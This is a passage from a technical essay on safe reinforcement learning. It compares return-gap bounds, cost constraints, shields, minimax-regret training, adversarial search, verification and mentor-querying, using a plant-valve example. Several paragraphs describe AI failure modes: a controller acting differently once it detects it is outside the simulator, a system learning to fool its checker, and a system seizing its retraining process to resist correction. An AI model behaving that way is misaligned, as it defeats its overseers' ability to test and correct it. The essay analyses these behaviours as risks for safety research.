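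The learner has no such shortcut in the plant, because no action makes alarms more frequent. About one run in a thousand includes an alarm, so learning even a decision with the largest possible gap takes on the order of 1,000 runs. If two ways of closing the valve differed in value by 0.01, finding the better one would take about ten million runs. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies the same obstacle. A learner with a simulator avoids it by going straight to the state it needs to learn about.

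A learner that only needs a small return gap can skip most of this work, as some exploration algorithms do by ignoring hard-to-reach states. If no policy reaches a state with probability above $W$, the learner can tolerate an action loss of about $\varepsilon/W$ there. With $W = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tolerable loss is 100 times the whole range of values, so the learner needs no data on alarms. To find an action within 0.1 of the best in that state, it would need about 100,000 runs. An action-level guarantee takes more runs as the state becomes rarer, even though a return guarantee needs less data there.

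MOCA therefore guarantees the exact optimal policy only if $\varepsilon$ is less than a third of the smallest product of reachability and action loss, and a second condition on reachability also holds. For the plant's valve, that product is at most about 0.001, so the engineers would have to ask for a return within 0.03% of the best.

Comparing whole policies by their return doesn't solve the problem either. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, consider two policies that differ only in two rare states, which occur with probabilities $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The first policy acts correctly only in the more common state, and the second only in the rarer one. The first has the higher return, so a learner that picks the better policy still acts wrongly in the rarer state. Even this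 choice takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ runs, because the learner must learn how often each state occurs.

Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, express the general limit as a game. The learner picks an exploration policy, and an adversary picks an alternative environment with a different optimal policy. Let $\Gamma$ be the average information per run that distinguishes the true environment from the alternative when both sides play as well as they can. To be wrong with probability at most $\eta$, any algorithm needs on average at least

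$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\eta}$$

runs. Suppose the right action at an alarm saves the plant nine times in ten and the wrong one only once in ten, and the learner does not know whether the valve is fitted normally or backwards. Each alarm then provides about 1.76 units of information, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each run about 0.00176. For 95% confidence, the learner needs at least about 1,200 runs. If alarms were ten times rarer, it would need 12,000. Kone and Jamieson's algorithm reaches the limit as $\eta$ approaches zero. It repeatedly samples a plausible environment in which the current best guess would be wrong, and explores where that environment differs from its current estimate.

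All these counts assume that every run starts fresh, no matter how badly the last one ended, which is true in a simulator but not in a real plant.

### Limits on expected violations

Instead of learning which actions are bad, designers can list them and restrict them directly, for instance with the cost budget of a constrained Markov decision process. Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of a violation and $d$ the budget. Grouped by state like the return gap, the standard discounted constraint, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses, is

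$$\sum_s n^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most methods for constrained processes limit cumulative cost. Such a limit has the same form as the lemma, with costs in place of action losses, so a violation in a rarely visited state again adds little to the total.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter constraint, which requires the discounted cost to stay below the threshold with probability 1 rather than on average. The table shows four kinds of constraint applied to the plant, where ignoring an alarm has a cost of 1.

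| Constraint | Controller that ignores every alarm | What the constraint still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost of at most 0.001 | Passes, with a cost of 0.00099 | Ignoring every alarm |
| Probability of an ignored alarm in a 100-step run of at most 1% | Passes, with a probability of 0.1% | Ignoring every alarm |
| Discounted cost of at most 0.01 with probability 1 | Fails | Ignoring every alarm from step 459 onward |
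| Zero probability of ignoring an alarm in the warning state | Fails | No ignored alarms |

The third constraint has a loophole because a violation at step 459 counts for only $0.99^{459}$, or just under 0.01. Only the fourth constraint is a guarantee on each action.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an expected-cost limit can bound the probability of any failure during a run. For a run with steps 0 to $T$ and an acceptable failure probability $q$, each step gets an allowance of $q/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $q$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot be higher than that. With discounting, the allowance has to shrink to

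$$\frac{q\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T+1}}$$

to give the same guarantee. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 100$, this lowers it from $0.0099q$ to $0.0057q$. For $T = 100{,}000$ it is less than $10^{-438}q$, so the constraint amounts to an outright ban on unsafe steps. A designer who wants a limit on failures over a long run should leave the cost undiscounted.

### Shields

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. It lets the action through if it is permitted in the current state, and otherwise substitutes a permitted one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018.

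A state is safe if some way of acting from it is certain to avoid the bad states. The classical shield permits an action only if every state it can lead to is safe, so by induction, a run that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe states. In the plant, the shield replaces "ignore the alarm" with "close the valve" in the warning state. This works with any controller, even an untrained one, and small risks can't add up because the probability of ignoring an alarm is exactly zero. Where a shield applies, it therefore guarantees safety even in rarely visited states, which a small return gap does not.

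The guarantee depends on a correct model and a correct list of bad states. If an installer has fitted the valve backwards, a shield based on the original plans forces the controller to ruin the plant at the first alarm, even if the controller has learned the right action. A shield also does not prevent harms that nobody listed, such as waste water in the river.

Researchers have tried to relax the need for a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range for each transition probability that matters for safety and permits only actions that are safe for every value in the range. This guarantees safety with high confidence, both during and after learning. In the experiments, shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities sometimes allowed safety violations. But the ranges narrow only as data accumulate. A learner that has never encountered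 an alarm cannot rule out that the valve is backwards, so it cannot certify either action. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a model. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of this estimate, which is likely to be lowest in rare states, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

When no action is completely safe, the classical shield may block almost everything, so designers have to accept some probability of failure. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine a popular alternative that blocks an action only if it raises the risk too far above the minimum for that state. They show that such state-by-state checks do not guarantee any overall level of safety. For example, suppose the acceptable overall risk is 10%, and at each of two alarms the controller can take a shortcut with a 6% chance of ruin. Taking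 one shortcut is acceptable, but taking both carries a combined risk of 11.6%, so the shield should permit the second only if the controller did not take the first.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that remembers the whole history, can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave every acceptable controller alone. Their proof uses an example of the following kind. Suppose a plant starts with one of two faults, each with probability one half, and the acceptable risk of ruin is 50%. One controller takes a ruinous action only after the first fault, and another only after the second, so both are within the limit. A third takes the ruinous action after either fault and is certain to ruin the plant. The shield observes only the fault that occurred, not what the controller would have done after the other. Allowing the ruinous action after both faults therefore fails to stop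 the third controller, while blocking it after either fault interferes with an acceptable one.

They therefore settle for safe shields that permit as much as possible without breaking the limit. They build these shields from records of histories and actions, but a permissive shield can require many records.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem of accumulating risk by making a risk budget part of the state. At the start, the budget is the acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and each must be at least an upper estimate of the smallest risk achievable from its state. These rules keep the overall probability of failure within the original budget, however long the run lasts. If the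 plant's controller starts with a budget of 1% and ignores the first alarm with probability 0.5%, it has about 0.5% left for all later alarms together. Once the budget is used up, it has to close the valve every time. To use the method, designers must know the transition probabilities relevant to safety and label the unsafe states.

### Safety of the whole policy

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already argued that a list of safe states or actions is not enough in general. They define an agent as safe if, when recalled at a random time, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. For instance, a robot helicopter should be able to land whenever the experiment ends.

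In Moldovan and Abbeel's first counter-example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 80%, while the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. The shared action and state therefore cannot be called safe or unsafe on their own. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that safety also depends on how often a policy visits a state. Likewise, with the alarms, a controller that takes a 1% risk once is much safer than one that takes it at every alarm.

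The counter-example doesn't contradict the result about classical shields, because it concerns cases where a policy may take some risk. If the designers know the model and some policy avoids ruin with certainty, checking each action is enough.

In their second counter-example, the agent does not know which of two environments it is in. It can move to a state from which the way back is the upper path in one environment and the lower path in the other. A safe return exists in both environments, but no single plan is safe in both. The plant whose valve may be backwards has the same structure.

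Averaging the possible models can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a valve either always works or always sticks, with equal probability, and the controller can try it as often as it likes. In the averaged model, each attempt has a one-half chance of working, so repeated attempts are certain to succeed eventually. In reality, the probability of ever succeeding is one half, however many times the controller tries. Moldovan and Abbeel's third counter-example is a policy that is safe in the averaged model but unsafe given what the agent knows.

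Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists under an uncertain model is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm avoids this problem by imposing a condition that is easier to check but stricter, so it may rule out some safe policies. In their experiments, it explored grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, including simulated Martian terrain. The algorithm also lets the agent use what it observes in one state to update its beliefs about another. They consider this critical because an agent has to learn about a dangerous action before trying it.

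## Can worst-case training or cheap mistakes stand in for these guarantees?

A guarantee for every state or every action requires data from each dangerous state, or someone who already knows how to act there. Designers who have neither can use a second program to search for the situations the controller handles worst, then train the controller on those. They can also change the plant so that no single mistake does much harm.

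### Training on the worst level

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies worst-case training in a family of related environments called *levels*. Each level is a complete Markov decision process, and the policy can observe which level it is in. In the paper's running example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that heads for that corner usually finds it. Finding the cheese is the true goal, and reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse still runs skillfully to the corner, which is a malign failure in the terms used earlier.

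A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ in true return. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

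Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy with a return gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return there. To construct it, take a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and, in each distinguishing level, pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than $C$. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns. Averaging over levels gives

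$$\text{gap in training} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{gap in deployment} > \beta C$$

This is the first-entry argument again, with the distinguishing levels as the set $B$. It adds that the behavior in $B$ can be a consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. In the plant example, suppose a share $\alpha$ of the simulated plants start with the alarm sounding and the others never have an alarm. A controller that ignores alarms then loses $99\alpha$ on average, so it meets the tolerance of 0.1 if no more than about one plant in a thousand starts with an alarm.

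Their alternative to maximizing the average return is to minimize the largest *regret*, where the regret $G(\pi;\theta)$ is the return gap of policy $\pi$ within level $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks the level with the largest regret, and the agent trains to reduce its regret there. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the adversary pick a distribution over levels, but an average cannot exceed the largest value, so the two versions agree.)

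Their second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective has a return gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, under any mix of levels. The best possible value is zero, because the policy observes the level and so a single policy can be optimal in all of them. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so on average over any mix. The bound excludes the misgeneralizing policy of the first theorem as long as $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $\beta C$. Conversely, a policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under every mix of levels must have a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level.

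Minimax regret is thus a sup-norm guarantee over levels rather than states. Within a level, rare and late states still contribute little to regret. If every simulated plant starts in *running* with the usual rate of alarms, a controller that ignores every alarm has a regret of 0.098 in each plant and meets a tolerance of 0.1 even in the worst one. The adversary can expose this controller only if the family includes a level that starts with an alarm, where the controller's regret is 99.

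The choice of regret over return matters because an adversary that minimized return would pick a plant already in ruins, where every controller earns 0. All controllers would then have the same worst-case return, and training could not improve it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst return can lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy. Regret in a ruined plant is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret instead picks plants where the controller earns less than it could.

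The second proof fails if the policy cannot observe the level. If every run starts with an alarm and the controller cannot tell whether its valve is fitted backwards, the best policy is a coin toss, which leaves a regret of about 50 in both kinds of plant. The controller could then have a regret of 50 in any other level without raising the maximum, so training does not push it to improve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case that allows for unavoidable regret. They suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues (2024) could remove the problem.

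### Three grid worlds

The first theorem proves only that a misgeneralizing policy exists within the tolerance. To see whether training finds one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested the trained agents on both kinds of level. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed distribution.

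| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, where the cheese usually lies | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they earned a high return as measured by the proxy goal, so they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. Training in these worlds readily produced the harmful policies that a small return gap permits, even when several levels in a hundred gave a reward signal against the proxy. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the one world where the researchers report trying it.

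They compared this with two existing methods that approximate the regret-maximizing adversary. One, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. It alternates between testing the agent on new random levels, which may be added to the store, and training it on stored levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels and tests the agent on the results.

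Both need an estimate of regret, and therefore of the best return possible in a level. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. As an idealized alternative, the researchers computed the best return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible because the mazes are simple.

In most cases the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. This helps because of the visitation-ratio bound. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mix, a return gap of $\varepsilon$ over the mix limits the average regret on them to $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so raising the share from 0.1% to 50% makes the limit 500 times tighter. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal, while every regret-based method learned it with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact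 regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the adversary usually had none to find, because ACCEL's changes in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A further experiment allowed changes that could do so, and there ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralization even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

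In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that world have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return in them by luck. Its highest return so far is therefore far below the best possible return, which makes its estimated regret small, and the adversary passes over the levels that would correct it. The same problem would arise in the plant, because a controller that has ignored the alarm in every run that started with one has never earned more than 0 in those runs. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 99.

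This approach does not require designers to know the proxy goal or the distinguishing levels in advance, but they must be able to generate those levels, and the reward must be correct in them. Designers cannot generate states that occur only in deployment, so a controller that recognizes the simulator by its temperature readings could have no regret in any simulated plant and still ignore every real alarm. In the plant that pollutes a river, the reward is incorrect. An adversary that maximizes regret would select the levels in which the controller still treats its waste water, and training on them would teach it to stop.

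### Searching for failures and proving their absence

The theorem on minimax regret assumes an adversary that finds the worst case exactly. If the adversary only comes within $\delta$ of the largest regret, the guarantee loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$. In a small maze, one can compute $\delta$. For a large system, nobody knows $\delta$, because it depends on failures that the search has missed.

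The same difficulty affects *adversarial training* in general, in which a program searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and developers train the system on them. Suppose that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching then turns up 23 failures, and a thousand years turn up only 33. A widely used system meets far more situations than its testers can try, so users would run into the next failures first. The Go programs that lost to new adversaries after nine rounds of attack and defense fit this pattern. Even if developers removed the last failure, they would have no way of knowing it.

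Developers can make the adversary's job easier by letting it inspect the system's internals, or by letting it change internal signals directly instead of searching for inputs that produce them. These direct changes need limits, because an adversary with full control over the internals can make any system fail.

Another option is to ask the adversary for a description of a situation instead of a complete input. This helps with triggers such as the factors of a huge number, which the adversary can describe but not produce. For a description $D$, developers would then penalize the system in training by an estimate of

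$$\Pr(\text{input fits } D) \times \Pr(\text{system misbehaves} \mid \text{input fits } D)$$

where both probabilities refer to inputs in deployment. The product can never exceed the total probability of misbehavior, so a large value for any one description is a warning. Multiplying by the first factor also stops the adversary from dwelling on situations that will never occur. To estimate the second factor without an actual input, the checker has to work out from the internals what the system would do. Penalizing a system for what a checker finds may also teach the system to satisfy the checker, and then the misbehavior is harder to detect than before. Supporters of this approach reply that the checker only has to work before the system becomes deceptive, which would reduce the problem to ordinary overfitting.

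The goal of *verification* is to prove that no input in a given set leads to failure. There are usually far too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof typically covers a wider but simpler set. For a neural network, this could be all internal values within certain ranges, including combinations that no real input produces. If nothing in the wider set causes a failure, no real input does either. However, the proof may fail even when the network is safe.

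Engineers at the plant could state exactly what they want to prove, that the controller closes the valve for every combination of sensor readings that includes an alarm. For a general-purpose system, nobody can yet completely describe acceptable behavior. One proposal is to use a slow but trusted model of a human supervisor as the specification, since developers need it only for the proof and not while the system runs. Critics object that a worst-case guarantee would probably require consulting such a model vastly more often than training does, and that this ratio grows as the environment gets more complex. Supporters reply that the overhead may be modest if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the network's capacity. Both sides accept that this will be true for some properties and not for others.

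Developers can also try to understand what a network computes and look for conditions that would make it act differently. This is most promising for malign failures, which have to use parts of the network that were active in training. Once they understand a failure, developers can create examples of it and train on them. Repeating this many times is risky because it removes the failures developers can understand and may leave the others. A cautious developer who finds a potential catastrophe this way would treat it as a near miss and rethink the design instead of patching the one case.

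Work from 2025 and 2026 has made parts of this program more concrete but has not completed it. The maze experiments show that a search guided by regret can amplify a failure that appears in one level out of 100,000, at least where the best return is easy to compute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, which would help the search keep pace. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and the staged estimates for language models make it easier to measure how often rare failures occur, but they can't prove that a failure never occurs. Robust shields come closest to a proof because they check actions rather than the network itself, but they still need data on the dangerous states.

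### When no single mistake matters much

A different approach accepts that the controller will sometimes fail and limits what a failure can cost. Suppose a controller has taken $n$ steps without a failure and will take $m$ more under the same conditions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in those $m$ steps is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next million is about one half. But if the plant can survive $d-1$ failures, the relevant probability is that of $d$ or more, which is roughly the first probability raised to the power $d$. If the chance of at least one failure is 10%, the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. The starting assumption about failure rates is pessimistic, but the benefit of tolerating a few failures does not depend much on it.

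A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. These periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. To make this precise, suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if it chooses $y$ at decision $t$ and an *aligned* system, one that acts as its designers intend, makes all later decisions. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$ for any two choices. This is the most that one decision can cost, much like the largest action loss. Finally, let $k$ be the delay in retraining, so that data from decision $t$ can influence the system only from decision $t+k$ onward. The target is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

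$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

The shortfall per decision is then $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which goes to zero as the system keeps running.

The argument for this bound has two steps. The first uses the same cancellation as the proof of the performance difference lemma. Let $y_t$ be the system's choice and $y_t^*$ an aligned system's choice at the same point. Choosing $y_t$ and letting an aligned system make all later choices gives the same expected utility as reaching decision $t+1$ and choosing $y_{t+1}^*$. The total shortfall is therefore the expected sum of the losses from each choice, $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$.

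The second step bounds this sum with a standard result about online learning, in which a model keeps training on the data that arrive while it is in use. Take $k = 1$, so that the parameters $w_t$ move after every decision by a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss. If $w^*$ are the parameters of an aligned model, expanding the square gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - w^*\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

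If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the excess loss at step $t$ is at most $g_t\cdot(w_t - w^*)$. Adding up all steps cancels the distances in between, and the total excess loss is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,G^2\,T}{2}$$

where $D$ is the initial distance from $w^*$ and $G$ the largest gradient. With $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ this equals $DG\sqrt{T}$, and $G$ grows in proportion to $\rho$.

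The calculation doesn't require the situations to come from a fixed distribution. When conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while, but it then trains on the new situations and recovers. The coverage problems that made the concentrability coefficients so large therefore disappear, as long as its mistakes in the meantime are tolerable.

A good setting gives 1 per step and a poor one gives 0.9, so a decision between them can lose at most 0.1. With retraining every 100 steps and a run of a million steps, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is 10,000, or 1% of the production, ignoring constant factors. At an alarm, one decision can lose all the remaining production, so $\rho$ is close to a million. The formula then gives $10^{11}$, which is 100,000 times the most the plant could produce. The bound is useless here because the controller can learn from ruining the plant only after the plant is ruined.

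The delay can also let small mistakes add up to a large loss. If 1,000 plants share one controller, take a step every second and send in their data for retraining once a day, they make 86 million decisions before a correction arrives. The system must also be unable to interfere with its own correction. A system that could take over the retraining process, or seize enough resources to resist it, would be in a high-stakes situation by definition, so the bound does not cover the case people worried about deceptive alignment fear most.

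Another gap is that a neural network's loss is not convex, and no comparable bound is available for it. Defenders of the argument reply that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, and that where gradient descent falls short, it handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike. This reply is plausible, but it is a heuristic rather than a proof.

The calculation also takes the utilities as given, so low stakes remove the problem of rare catastrophes but not the problem of choosing the right objective. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Harm that the reward omits can also build up from decisions that each look harmless, as when the plant dumps a little waste water at a time.

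Engineers can sometimes make mistakes less harmful. Suppose a mechanical cut-off closes the valve whenever the controller ignores an alarm, and restarting the plant takes 60 steps. A controller that ignores every alarm then loses about 60 steps of production in 100,000, or 0.06%. With the cut-off in place, a small return gap does mean little harm, as in backgammon. But the cut-off works like a shield, so engineers have to know in advance that ignored alarms are the mistake to guard against.

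### Asking before an irreversible step

If the harm from a mistake cannot be kept small, the controller can ask for help before acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a sequence of $T$ situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. The agent starts with no knowledge of the dangers and receives no feedback except the mentor's answers. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor while asking in a share of situations that shrinks as $T$ grows.

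The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by $n$ numbers and assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a nearby situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

They first prove that this alone is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of situations causes a catastrophe with probability approaching 1 as $T$ grows, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. For example, take a million situations, 1,000 questions,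 30,000 sections and $L = 1$. In the sections it has not asked about, the agent guesses wrong half of the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of about one in 120,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million situations is then only about 2%.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It follows the prediction if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation before, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity rule limits the risk of each one. As $T$ grows, the agent's total excess risk of catastrophe goes to zero.

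*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where the agent must also collect reward. The process never resets, and some actions have permanent effects. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would collect from the same start state, where each continues from the states its own actions lead to. An agent that ruins the plant at the first alarm therefore falls short of the mentor by everything the mentor would still have produced. The R-max guarantee does not include this loss, because it counts behavior in a ruined plant as optimal.

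The bound comes from balancing three quantities. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the agent asks about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions, and with that much data the learning algorithm makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes. The agent trusts a prediction only within a distance of $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$ from an earlier answer, so each mistake adds a risk of at most about that size. The total risk of ending up in worse states than the mentor is the product

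$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}} \times T^{-\frac{2}{2n+2}} = T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

Since worse states can reduce total reward by at most $T$, the total shortfall is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, as is the number of questions. Both shrink toward zero relative to $T$ as $T$ grows, so in the long run the agent performs about as well as the mentor and almost stops asking questions.

The long run can be very long. The table shows the share of steps at which the agent asks, again without constants and logarithms.

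| Numbers describing a state ($n$) | Share of steps with a question, $T$ = 1 million | Share of steps with a question, $T$ = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers per state, the share would fall to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. This is partly because their agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and they expect that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because one of its steps takes too much computation.

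For the plant, asking a mentor has an advantage over every method that relies on the controller's own experience. The controller asks because a first alarm is rare and unlike anything in its experience. A mentor who knows how the valve is fitted can then tell it which action to take, which the controller could not work out alone by being cautious.

This depends on the controller detecting that a situation is new. The theorem assumes that the controller can measure the distance between states perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one is an open problem. If the alarm is one signal among 10,000 sensor readings, a crude distance measure may rate the warning state as nearly identical to normal operation. The controller would then follow its prediction without asking for help.
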